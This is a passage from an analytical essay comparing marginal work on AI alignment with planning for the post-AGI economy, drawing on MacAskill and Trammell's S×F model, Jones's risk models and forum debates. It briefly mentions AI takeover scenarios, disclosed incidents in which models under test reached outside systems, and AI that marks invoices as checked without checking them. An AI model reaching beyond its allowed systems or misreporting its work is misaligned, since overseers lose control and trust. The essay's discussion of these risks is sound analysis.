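If the fund buys too many shares, it can sell them, but mistakes about who controls the companies are harder to reverse. Under Sanders's bill, a seven-member commission would vote half the stock of the largest AI companies, and a president who captured the commission could use those votes to keep power. Non-voting shares would remove this danger, but the public would then have no say in how the companies used their AI.

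Taxes are easier to change. In 2026 legislators and companies proposed taxing AI tokens, capital gains and AI companies themselves, and *Minimum Standards for Taking AI Seriously* calls for a federal wealth tax. If a token tax turned out to penalize useful work, or if AI systems stopped using tokens, Congress could amend it the following year. But some investment might have moved abroad permanently by then.

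Governments that wait to plan taxes on AI could lose the power to collect them. O'Keefe and colleagues expect taxes on enormous AI profits to be much harder to introduce after the profits exist, because the company earning them will have so much to spend on lobbying. A government could also run short of money if wages fell faster than it could write new tax laws and train people to enforce them. It therefore makes sense to set up the tax early, at a low rate, and to learn how to measure AI profits and stop companies from hiding them. Governments can decide on a later rate once they know how much wages have fallen.

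### Retraining and a constitution

Of the parts of a post-AGI settlement, retraining has the weakest case for starting early. O'Keefe and colleagues mention the worry that technology may change faster than people can retrain, so that workers' new skills are useless by the time they finish a course. *Minimum Standards for Taking AI Seriously* quotes the AI executive Matt Shumer making the same point about 2026: "Whatever you retrain for, it's improving at that too."

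A government loses very little by delaying a large retraining program meant for a world in which human labor earns little, because the program would not work in that world anyway. Training grants such as those Anthropic proposes at 5% unemployment are a form of present relief. They help while there are still better-paid jobs to move into, and that opportunity disappears one occupation at a time. Although a government can cancel a bad program within a year, a bookkeeper who spent two years learning a trade that AI then took over can't get those years back. The case for training tax inspectors and benefit officials to use AI is stronger, since they will need those skills whatever happens to other jobs.

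A detailed constitution for the post-AGI economy would be the most dangerous of these measures to adopt too early. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that the constitution of a future world government, with AI systems to enforce it and no rival states, could last for an extremely long time. Advanced AI might also make some agreements binding forever, even if every signatory came to regret them. People writing permanent rules about property and income in 1925 would have known very little modern macroeconomics and never seen a computer. People writing such rules today might be just as ignorant of what matters after AGI.

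Most details of the post-AGI economy can be settled later, but some limits on power should be set before any small group controls the most capable AI. After that, the group would have no reason to accept a rule against seizing the state or a duty to share what the AI produces. People could adopt a few such limits now, along with a way to amend them that no single company or official controls, and leave the distribution of income to later legislatures.

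## Comparing extra effort on safety and on the economy

Setting limits on power early takes money, researchers and political attention that could go to alignment instead. Choosing between the two requires a common measure of what extra work on each would achieve.

William MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell propose a way to make this comparison in *Supplement* (2025), the technical part of an essay series from Forethought, an organization that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. They use two quantities. Surviving (S) is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if people avoid one, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

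### Surviving times Flourishing

MacAskill and Trammell start by splitting the expected value of an action into two periods:

expected value = value before 2100 + value after 2100

They then assume longtermism, the view that nearly everything at stake in our choices lies in the far future. On that view the best action must be close to the best for the period after 2100, so they drop the first term. They split the second by whether a catastrophe happens:

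value after 2100 = S × (value if people avoid catastrophe) + (1 − S) × (value if they don't)

On their scale, 0 is the extinction of all life that began on Earth and 1 is the best feasible future, by which they mean one at the 99.99th percentile of the futures a person thinks possible. A catastrophe is anything that essentially guarantees a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero, so the last term is close to zero by definition. Finally, they assume that nothing people do now changes the chance of surviving later centuries. That chance is then the same for every option and doesn't affect the comparison, which leaves:

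expected value ≈ S × F

The earlier worked example used the same product, with S written as P and F as K. An AI takeover counts against S only if it leaves almost nothing of value. If the AI went on to build a mediocre civilization, the loss would count against F instead.

### A rule for the next unit of effort

Because S and F multiply, what matters is how much an action raises each one in proportion to its present level. If an action raises S by a fraction *s* and F by a fraction *f*, the new value is:

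S(1 + *s*) × F(1 + *f*) = SF × (1 + *s* + *f* + *sf*)

For small changes *sf* is tiny, so the action raises expected value by about *s* + *f*. A unit of safety work is therefore better than a unit of transition work when:

*s* + *f* from safety work > *s* + *f* from transition work

Suppose S is 0.8 and F is 0.1. Safety work that raises S to 0.81 increases expected value by 1.25%. Transition work that raises F to 0.101 increases it by 1%, so safety work is slightly better. But if the same transition work also raised S to 0.804, perhaps by making a war less likely, it would increase expected value by about 1.5% in total, more than the safety work.

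Both factors are necessary, since the product is zero if either is zero. We therefore can't rank one above the other just because it is necessary, and the choice of where to put extra effort depends on the sizes of *s* and *f*.

### How much room each factor has

In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill puts S above 80% and F below 10%. He and Trammell use 80% for S and 10% for F in their main example.

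At those values, raising S by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, while raising F by one percentage point adds 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, which is eight times as much.

MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare equal proportional cuts in the amounts by which S and F fall short of 1, which are 0.2 and 0.9. Removing 1% of the risk adds 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.0002, while removing 1% of the shortfall in F adds 0.8 × 0.009 = 0.0072, or 36 times as much. The ratio is the same for complete solutions, since eliminating the risk would add 2% of the value of the best feasible future and making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72%. Raising F from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

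| S | F | Value of a point of F, in points of S | Value of a 1% cut in F's shortfall, relative to a 1% cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 9,801 |

Forethought's overall estimate is that the problem of poor futures has about 100 times the scale of the problem of not surviving.

Flourishing offers more room for improvement in every row of the table because S is higher than F. On both measures, whichever of Surviving and Flourishing is lower has more room for improvement. Some people think S is very low. Greg Colbourn, a donor who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thought misaligned superintelligence was about 90% likely to wipe out the biosphere this century unless a global moratorium stopped its development. He gave this estimate in Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill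 and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion on the EA Forum, a website about how to do the most good. If S is 0.1 and F is 0.5, a 1% cut in risk is worth nine times as much as a 1% cut in F's shortfall.

MacAskill's estimate of F is low largely because he sets a high standard. In the symposium he described a very large, happy population living at peace on a restored Earth and in the rest of the solar system for five billion years. Humanity could reach about 10²² stars. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use, this utopia achieves less than one part in 10²² of what is possible. MacAskill found this assumption hard to accept, because it implies that we should give up the certain utopia for a one in 10²² chance of ideal societies around every star, with near-certain extinction otherwise.

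If value levels off instead, a pleasant future could be close to the best possible one. With S at 0.8 and F at 0.9, a 1% cut in risk is worth 2.25 times as much as a 1% cut in F's shortfall. The factor of 36 therefore depends on a moral view about whether bigger is better, as well as on forecasts. The earlier worked example used this more modest standard when it valued an aligned world without an economic plan at 0.5 or more.

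### Saving a badly run world

MacAskill and Trammell also think that the usual estimates of the value of safety work are too high, because worlds that need saving are probably worse than average in other ways. They imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run.

| | Well-run world | Badly run world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe | 2% | 38% | 20% |
| F | 19% | 1% | 10% |

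Suppose people learn that their safety work has prevented a catastrophe. Of every 40 catastrophes, 38 happen in badly run worlds, so there is a 95% chance that their world is badly run. The future they saved has an expected value of 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%, compared with the 10% they might have assumed, so a point of S is worth about a fifth of what it seemed.

The adjustment works if safety efforts prevent the same proportion of catastrophes in both kinds of world, but some efforts may not. For example, a demanding testing regime might succeed only in worlds with competent governments, which are the ones most worth saving. If safety work cut the risk by one percentage point in each world, the worlds it saved would have an average F of 10%, and the discount would disappear.

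MacAskill and Trammell also mention an opposing consideration. If each computer could produce far more intelligence than it does now, AI might improve dangerously fast, but a surviving civilization could also achieve more with its computers. Preventing a takeover would then tend to save especially valuable futures. They think the argument about badly run worlds is stronger, but call this debatable.

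### Neglectedness and tractability

MacAskill and Trammell consider scale, neglectedness and tractability. Scale is how much room there is for improvement. Neglectedness is how little effort other people already put into a problem. Tractability is how much of the problem extra effort would solve.

MacAskill and Trammell estimate that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than Surviving, because most people want to stay alive and few care what happens around other stars. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, reducing the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the country by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 a person, or more than $1 trillion in total. MacAskill and Trammell don't expect the country to spend that much, but they expect some of this demand for safety to appear as the dangers become more obvious. Toby Tremlett, who organized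 the symposium, doubted that a figure designed for much smaller decisions applies at this scale. On the Flourishing side, *The case for trying to make good futures better* estimates that around ten people work specifically on achieving a near-best long-term future.

This estimate doesn't apply to the economic transition. Finance ministries, trade unions, political parties and thousands of economists already work on jobs and incomes, and voters who lose their wages will demand help. Some specific questions can still be neglected. MacAskill and Trammell point out that many people work against autocracy but very few work on preventing military coups that use AI. The question of who should own AI companies once wages have mostly disappeared may be similarly neglected, though Sanders's bill is a sign that this is changing.

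On tractability, MacAskill and Trammell admit that "if the case for work on Flourishing fails, it probably fails here". A company can pay for alignment research on its own, but rules on the rights of AI systems or the use of space need many governments to agree. People who would lose from such rules may fight them. New fields also take years to produce anything useful, so MacAskill and Trammell think this work looks better if AGI is at least three years away. They guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than Surviving overall, which roughly cancels its advantage in neglectedness. In the symposium five months earlier, MacAskill had thought that the advantage in neglectedness outweighed the disadvantage in tractability.

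They have some reasons for optimism. A decade ago, preventing an AI takeover seemed hopeless to them, and people who wanted to help had almost nowhere to work or donate. Dozens of organizations now work on the problem.

They also argue that tractability usually varies less than scale or neglectedness. Suppose each doubling of effort solves another 10% of a typical problem. If a problem were ten times less tractable, each doubling would solve only 1% of it, so solving 10% would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the original effort. Problems that hard are rare, except among those that people have no idea how to approach.

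Taken literally, these estimates imply that an extra unit of effort on Flourishing would do about 100 times as much good as one on Surviving, because its scale is 100 times greater and the other two factors cancel. For the two to be equal, Flourishing would have to be 1,000 to 10,000 times less tractable. Yet MacAskill and Trammell claim only that Flourishing is at least in the same "ballpark" of priority as Surviving, and MacAskill gives tractability as the reason he isn't confident that it ranks higher. Their caution is sensible, because each of the three estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

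### Where jobs and incomes fit

F refers to value over the very long run, which most policy on jobs and incomes doesn't aim to improve. Wage insurance that lets a family keep its home for two years matters enormously to that family, but it has almost no effect on value over the next billion years. MacAskill and Trammell exclude everything that happens before 2100, including this kind of benefit, in the first step of their derivation. Concluding from the S×F model that wage insurance is nearly worthless therefore only restates the assumption that near-term benefits don't count.

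MacAskill accepts that people have special obligations to those alive today, and says that these generally favor work on Surviving. That is reasonable when the alternative is deciding who should govern distant stars, but much less obvious when it is helping workers who have lost their jobs, since those workers are alive today too.

Economic measures can change F if their effects last. In the symposium, Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, worried that improvements to values and institutions would fade over time, while extinction is permanent. MacAskill replied that AI could make institutions permanent by enforcing them, or by keeping rulers alive indefinitely. He thought such lock-in was quite a bit more likely this century than extinction. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction was at least as likely, though he said he hadn't thought about it much.

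If MacAskill is right, a rule that stops a few owners from controlling AI wealth forever could raise F a great deal, while the level of a basic income in 2035 would barely affect it. Of the areas he calls promising, only preventing a small group from concentrating power is close to economic policy. The others include giving AI good values, governing space and settling the rights of digital beings. Someone who uses the S×F model to argue for a national dividend would therefore have to show that the dividend helps prevent this concentration of power, or that it changes S.

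### The Existential Choices Debate Week

From 17 to 23 March 2025, members of the EA Forum debated a similar choice during the forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025). They voted on a statement that efforts to make "our extinction" less likely do more good, "on the margin", than efforts to improve the futures in which we survive.

The footnotes to the statement in Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025) defined two important terms. "On the margin" meant where the next talented person or funder would do the most good if they had no preference of their own. "Our" referred to all intelligent life that originated on Earth, including digital minds.

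Under that definition, AI could kill every human without causing "our" extinction, provided the AI survived. MacAskill pointed out that most work on AI safety and alignment would then count as increasing the value of futures where "we" survive. A person who thought nothing mattered more than stopping superintelligence from killing everyone could therefore consistently vote against the statement. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who gave AI risk top priority, did vote against it for this reason. William Kiely voted in favor, ignoring the footnote because it changed the statement's ordinary meaning.

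The definition also made extinction look like a small problem. Fin Moorhouse put the chance of it this century at much less than 1%, because he could hardly imagine an AI catastrophe that left no AI. MacAskill's figure was 1–5%, but he included events that would lead to extinction only much later, such as a disaster that killed most mammals, after which no intelligent species evolved again.

Tremlett considered changing the footnote so that a takeover by AI without consciousness or moral value would count as extinction. Cotton-Barratt objected that people would then have to agree on what was morally valuable before they could agree on what the question meant. Voters were answering different questions, so the balance of votes couldn't show how many would put alignment before other work.

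MacAskill suggested separating four aims: making sure there is any future for intelligent life, making futures under human control more likely, making those futures better, and making futures under AI control better. These categories fit the dispute over the post-AGI economy much better than the original statement did. Alignment research mainly makes human control more likely, and economic planning mainly improves the futures in which people keep control, though many projects do both. jackva, another forum member, thought the debate had little practical value because few projects differ predictably in whether they help survival or improve the future.

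Many people who voted for preventing extinction said they doubted that anyone could reliably improve the long-term future. David Manheim (2025) made the fullest case for this in *...but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, arguing that people know the likely causes of extinction and have some ways to reduce them, at least by not building the dangerous technology. The futures in which people survive are far more varied. An action that helps in one of them might do harm in another, and nobody knows how likely each one is. History also offers little evidence about how to steer a civilization for thousands of years.

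Tyler John, an AI researcher and philanthropic adviser, replied that people could build powerful AI agents with stable, well-understood goals, and those agents would determine what happened. Manheim answered that building such agents is simply alignment, and that trying it without much more progress in alignment would almost guarantee a terrible outcome. Derek Shiller made a more modest claim than John, that technology may help people design lasting institutions. Nick Laing agreed with Manheim about distant goals but listed movements that had improved the future by winning specific changes in their own time, including the abolition of slavery, women's suffrage and free HIV treatment.

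Laing's examples suggest how far Manheim's objection applies to economic policy. A government that sends cash to poor families can predict fairly well that they will be less poor next year, but not how the payments will affect the distribution of power in 2500. The S×F model mostly leaves out the predictable benefits of economic policy and counts the ones that are hardest to predict. Limits on concentrated ownership may be an exception, because preventing a permanent dictatorship doesn't require anyone to know what a free society would later choose.

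### Jones on growth and extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, takes almost the opposite approach to MacAskill and Trammell. His calculations mostly concern people alive now and don't require a theory of the best feasible future. According to Platypus Economics, a newsletter by a friend of his, Jones is now on leave from Stanford and working at Anthropic. He wrote his two papers on this subject before he went there.

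In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asks how long people should go on using an AI that makes them richer but might kill them all. Each year of use raises consumption by a rate *g* and brings a probability δ of extinction. People should stop when:

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = *g* ÷ δ

The left side rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra goods less. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times consumption per person. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk each year, *g* ÷ δ is 10, so people should use it until a year of life is worth ten times their consumption. How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, as in Growiec and Prettner's model.

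| Risk aversion | Years of using the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio is 5. This is already below 6, so people should not use the AI at all. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, so the table is more useful for showing how much the answer depends on the risk than for deciding what to do.

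In a second version of the model, people face the whole risk at once and then enjoy the benefits. The table shows the highest risk they should accept.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption immediately | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a risk aversion of 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, for the same reason as in Growiec and Prettner's model. Longer lives justify a much larger risk. Cutting the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra goods do. This benefit would come from medical progress, so it gives no particular support to redistribution.

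Jones notes that he leaves out spending on safety, which might make it worth waiting until the AI is less dangerous.

### Jones on spending for safety

Jones adds safety spending in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). A typical person has an income *y* and divides it between consumption *c* and safety *x*, so *c* + *x* = *y*. Spending more on safety lowers the risk of extinction. The person should keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, this happens when:

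*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness of spending × risk of extinction × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life is about 180 years of consumption, because US agencies value a life at $10 million and consumption per person is about $56,000 a year. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%, so people should spend a little under 2% of income on safety.

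This is Jones's cautious estimate. In his main calculation, the risk is 1% over ten years, and unlimited spending could remove half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At an American GDP of about $85,000 per person, this is roughly $13,400 per person each year, more than thirteen times Sanders's proposed dividend.

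The figure changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the main calculation | Best share of GDP to spend on safety each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% rather than 1% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A full year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years rather than 10 | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

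Jones also ran the model 10 million times with input values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. But it was zero in a third of the runs, usually because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

This bears on premise 4 of the survival-first argument, that extra effort can still improve the odds of alignment. Jones assumes that failure would kill everyone and still finds many cases in which people should spend nothing on safety, because the money would buy too little of it. He also has to assume how effective the spending would be, since nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research reduces the risk. He compares the problem with Covid-19, a virus with a death rate of about 0.3%, to which the United States responded by giving up nearly 4% of GDP. People knew that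 staying at home would slow the virus, but much less is known about what would make superintelligence safe.

### Why Jones doesn't compare safety with economic policy

Jones set out to study how much growth or consumption people should give up for safety, so his models include no other use for money. The models take income as given, and one typical person receives all of it. That person can't lose a job to a machine someone else owns, and a dividend would only give them back their own money. The models therefore can't show that safety should be funded ahead of a basic income.

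In Jones's main calculation, which assumes a 1% risk, the first dollar of safety spending is worth about three times as much as a dollar of average consumption. A rough extension suggests that giving the dollar to a poorer person might do more good. With a risk aversion of 2, the value of an extra dollar falls with the square of consumption, so a dollar is worth 16 times as much to somebody who lives on a quarter of average consumption as to an average person. The value of safety spending rises in proportion to the risk and would match this at a risk of about 5%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

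This comparison takes Jones's guesses about effectiveness as given and ignores future generations. Counting even one future generation would make safety spending worth about three times as much. The comparison also treats economic policy as a series of gifts, but a well-timed tax law might cost little to write and move a great deal of money for decades.

Jones also uses his first model to show that an average can hide disagreement, because poor people have more reason than rich people to gamble on growth. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk of death each year, and risk aversion is 2, a person with average consumption would want to use the AI for about 4.5 years. Someone with a quarter of the average would want to use it for about 18 years, at a total risk of 17%, and someone with twice the average would want to stop at once. But the poorer person would choose this only if her own consumption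 also grew by 10% a year. If all the growth went to the owners of AI, she would face the same risk and gain nothing.

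## How economic conditions and safety work affect each other

People who bear the risks of AI and get none of the gains have little reason to accept it, and their response could affect whether anyone solves alignment. The case for putting the economic transition first depends largely on this link. Alignment research and safety rules also affect the economy, because they change how quickly workers lose their jobs and which companies profit.

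### The transition-first argument

In a Barron's commentary that Mint reprinted in November 2026, Glenn Hubbard and Luke Pardue compare AI with the opening of trade with China. That trade lowered prices and created service jobs, but it hurt places that depended on manufacturing. Governments and companies failed to support the workers who lost out, and the political backlash against globalization continues. Hubbard and Pardue think the growing opposition to data centers in both parties may be the start of a similar backlash against AI.

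Ben Goertzel, who runs the AI marketplace SingularityNET, is more hopeful about what follows the transition but has the same worry about the transition itself. In *The Great Workplace Transition fails without new economic systems* (January 2026), he warns of a "lost generation" of mid-career workers whose jobs disappear faster than they can retrain. He gives no data for his claim that, without economic support, the transition could cause enough upheaval to prevent the better future.

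Neither piece explains why economic failure would make AI more dangerous. Someone who expects a misaligned superintelligence might even welcome a backlash that stopped companies from building data centers, because it would leave more time for alignment research. Advocates of the transition-first argument therefore have to show that unrest would damage safety work more than it would delay dangerous AI.

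*Labor Participation is an Alignment Risk*, an online essay by a developer who used to build economic models for hedge funds, argues that job losses could weaken a government's response to a dangerous AI system. Suppose that AI has already put a fifth of workers out of a job and the government has not replaced their wages. Some of them riot, and others vote for whoever promises to punish the people responsible. The new government dismisses the experts who test AI models and abandons talks with rival countries, although it needs both to respond to the danger.

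The essay's author personally estimates a 30–50% chance of sustained unemployment of 20% or more over 20 years. People whose work AI threatens may have more political influence than the factory workers who lost out to trade. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compares 417 occupations. In estimates from 2013, the jobs easiest to automate were those that people found least satisfying and meaningful. In estimates from 2023, this pattern weakened or even reversed, and the threatened occupations included teachers, therapists and senior executives.

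*Labor Participation is an Alignment Risk* also compares unemployment and AI by expected deaths alone. A 50% chance of 50 million deaths from unemployment and a 0.5% chance of 5 billion deaths from AI both come to 25 million expected deaths. The unemployment estimate relies on research by Harvey Brenner, who linked each extra percentage point of unemployment to a 2% rise in American mortality. But when unemployment in the United States rose from about 5% to 10% between 2007 and 2009, the age-adjusted death rate kept falling.

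Mass unemployment has not always ruined governments. During the depression of the 1930s, Germany became a dictatorship, while the United States created Social Security and the Securities and Exchange Commission. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) claims only that present harms from AI may magnify other existential risks. It describes itself as a first step and leaves others to estimate how likely each link is.

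In the earlier worked example, if a unit of planning made an economic collapse five percentage points less likely, and a collapse made catastrophe ten points more likely, planning would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe by half a point. For planning to match alignment work in that example, a collapse would have to make catastrophe about 26 points more likely. Any extra time a collapse gave alignment researchers would reduce that increase in risk.

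### Rivalry and the sharing of gains

Competition for profit could make AI less safe even if nobody lost a job. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) argues that an AI laboratory that slowed down alone would lose ground to its rivals, just as an ordinary firm would if it alone used higher productivity to cut hours. On this account, competition is why people still work roughly twice the 15-hour week that John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930, even though output per hour has risen about eightfold since then.

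This explanation is plausible, but Dasdan's paper is mostly theory. Its main evidence for AI is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. Companies aren't at war, and a company that has just had a public accident may gain customers by being careful. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed incidents in which models under test reached outside systems. These incidents show that testing can go wrong, but not that rivalry was the cause.

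If rivalry does lead companies to skip tests, sharing the gains might discourage this. Suppose two companies compete for a market worth 100. If both test their models fully, each has a 50% chance of winning. A company that skips testing while its rival tests has an 80% chance of winning. But each company that skips testing creates a 20% risk of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The table shows how much a company would gain on average.

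| Arrangement | Company's choice | If its rival tests | If its rival skips testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner keeps everything | Test | 50 | 16 |
| Winner keeps everything | Skip testing | 64 | 32 |
| Loser gets 35% | Test | 50 | 32.8 |
| Loser gets 35% | Skip testing | 47.2 | 32 |

When the winner keeps everything, each company does better by skipping tests, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip them, and each expects a payoff of 32 instead of the 50 it would expect if both tested. If the loser gets 35%, each company does better by testing.

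By contrast, if the government took half of the winnings to share with the public, every figure in the first two rows would fall by half and skipping tests would still pay best. A tax would make companies more careful only if they also feared losses that the tax didn't reduce, such as the deaths of their owners.

Sanders's fund might reduce rivalry in another way, because it would own half of every large AI company. It would gain nothing when one company beat another but would lose from a disaster, so its commissioners would have a financial reason to vote for testing. All of this is conjecture, since there seems to be no evidence yet on whether sharing gains makes real AI companies more careful.

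### Money for safety and public anger

A richer society may also spend more on safety. In Jones's first model, with a risk aversion of 2, if consumption fell by a fifth, the value of a year of life would fall from six times yearly consumption to about 4.6 times. By the rule in his later paper, the share of income people want to spend on safety would then fall by nearly a quarter, and their income would also be lower.

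*Labor Participation is an Alignment Risk* likewise predicts that mass unemployment would cut funding for alignment, but gives no figures. The prediction is more convincing for governments that rely on income tax than for AI companies and the donors who own shares in them. If AI replaced workers profitably, those companies and donors would have more money for alignment research, although they might not spend it that way.

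Workers' anger over lost jobs could also help safety by giving safety rules the votes they lack. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that people become more concerned when they hear about nearer harms such as lost jobs. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that the results support this.

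It is harder to predict which rules they would vote for. A legislature might require outside tests before companies release powerful models, or it might ban data centers in one state and lead companies to build them in another with weaker oversight. The American response to job losses from trade isn't encouraging. According to Hubbard and Pardue, wage insurance was among the best parts of the government's program for workers hurt by imports, but few people used it because the eligibility rules were strict.

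### Changing the economy to make AI safer

O'Neill and colleagues trace these pressures to an economy aimed at endless growth. They argue that such an economy rewards companies for putting speed and profit ahead of safety, and would produce AI trained to pursue growth at people's expense. Instead, they recommend post-growth economics, a family of theories that reject rising GDP as a goal for wealthy countries. AI would then aim to provide enough for everyone within environmental limits.

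Their proposals include:

- limits on the energy or computing power that AI uses
- not-for-profit or publicly owned laboratories, perhaps including an international one modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory
- AI tools that people use for specific problems, in preference to systems that act on their own
- guaranteed jobs in fields such as teaching and mental health, paid for with the gains from AI

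The claim about incentives is reasonable and resembles Dasdan's. The claim about training is weaker. Developers don't train models to raise GDP, and an AI told to provide enough for everyone could also misinterpret or ignore that goal. A system that stopped once it had met everyone's needs would probably do less damage than one that never stopped, but someone would still have to work out how to make it pursue that goal reliably.

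The main objection to the remedy is that no company or country can safely adopt it alone. If one country gave up growth and its rivals did not, the rivals would probably build AGI first. The leading AI countries would therefore have to change their economies together, and quickly. O'Neill and colleagues cite a forecast that puts the first general AI system in 2032. An international laboratory would reduce the rivalry, but the leading countries would have to overcome that rivalry before they could agree to create one.

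They also discuss an older objection to replacing markets, that no government can calculate what everyone needs. They suggest that AGI might be able to do this, with citizens voting on the options it offers. This makes the plan partly circular, because the new economy is supposed to make AGI safe but might not work well until people had an AGI they could trust.

Some of the proposals could work without the rest. For example, countries that still wanted growth could agree to limit computing power, which might slow an AI race. Changing who owns the laboratories is less certain to help, since OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later took on investors to pay for its research.

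### How safety work affects jobs

More reliable AI can replace workers sooner. Suppose a firm pays a clerk $60,000 to check 10,000 invoices a year, and she makes 50 mistakes that cost $200 each, for a total cost of $70,000. An AI system costs $5,000 but marks 4% of the invoices as checked without checking them. If each of those failures also costs $200, the AI costs $85,000 in total and the clerk keeps her job. If better alignment cuts the failures to 1%, the total falls to $25,000 and the firm replaces her.

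Nobody seems to have measured how many jobs depend on this kind of unreliability. Firms also hold back from using AI for other reasons, such as the law, their customers' preferences and the trouble of reorganizing. But if many jobs do depend on unreliability, people who expect alignment research to go well should also expect job losses sooner and have more reason to prepare for them.

Safety rules can delay job losses from AI. Suppose 10 million workers are going to lose jobs that pay $60,000 a year, and testing requirements delay each loss by six months. Together the workers keep $300 billion in wages, and the government gets another half-year to write a law. The rules may not delay the losses if employers can buy untested AI from abroad. Delay also postpones whatever benefits the AI would bring, such as new medicines.

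Rules can also leave the market to a few companies. *Fears about AI's existential risk are overdone, says a group of experts* (Agüera y Arcas, Richards, Sridhar and Lajoie, The Economist, 2023) considers a law that lets only a few companies deploy large language models. Those companies could charge high prices for essential tools and gain undemocratic power over social norms. Even a rule that applies to everyone can favor large companies. A test that costs $50 million would take half the annual revenue of a company that earns $100 million a year, but only 0.1% of the revenue of one that earns $50 billion.

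Agüera y Arcas worked at Google, which might have benefited from such a law, so his warning doesn't simply serve his employer's interests. But having fewer companies might make safety easier, since three can agree on a slower pace more easily than thirty. A safety rule could therefore reduce the risk of catastrophe while making the distribution of wealth worse. Legislators could partly offset this by taxing the surviving companies or taking a public stake in them.

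### Whether the two agendas compete for attention

Agüera y Arcas and his co-authors also claimed that calls to prevent extinction could distract regulators, the public, companies and researchers from harms that AI already causes, such as disinformation, surveillance and biased decisions. They called cheap machine labor an urgent economic challenge. In their view, dealing with today's harms is also the best way to reduce any existential risk.

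*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this kind of claim into steps. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. But the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the talk. The paper accepts that technology executives could still distract people from present harms by opposing regulation while promising to regulate themselves.

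Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public in three online survey experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

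The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings.

| What people rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12, uncertain |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not reported | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, uncertain |
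| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not reported | +0.36, uncertain | +0.07, uncertain |

"Uncertain" means that the effect could easily be due to chance after Hoes and Gilardi adjust for the number of hypotheses they tested. Only the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment supports the distraction claim, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group of the third experiment, people also thought immediate harms, including job losses, were more likely than existential ones.

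This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care much less about present harms. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further and treats the distraction claim as refuted. But a person can rate both dangers nine out of ten, while a foundation that spends a million dollars on one can't spend that money on the other. The participants also read only a few headlines, so the experiments can't show how years of news coverage affect a legislature's agenda or the careers that graduates choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the results don't settle questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

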